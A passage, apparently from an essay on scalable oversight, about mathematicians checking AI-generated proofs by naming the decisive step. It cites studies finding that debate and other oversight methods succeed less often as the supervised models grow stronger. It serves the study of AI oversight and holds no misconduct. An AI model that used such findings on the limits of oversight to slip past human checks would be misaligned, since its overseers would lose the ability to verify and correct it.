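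Asking the mathematician to name the decisive step would help separate the two kinds of rejection. Other mathematicians could check that step without rereading the whole proof, the model could try to repair it, or somebody could translate it into Lean. The mathematician's record would then depend on how many of the named steps turned out to be false, and disagreeing with the model wouldn't by itself count as a mistake.

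Oversight will probably get harder as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues compared four forms of oversight in 2025. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. Kenton and colleagues also cite a finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate without further training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If no mathematician can follow a proof closely enough to criticise it, the critic would have to be another model, and the mathematician would be judging an argument between two systems that both know more than the mathematician does.
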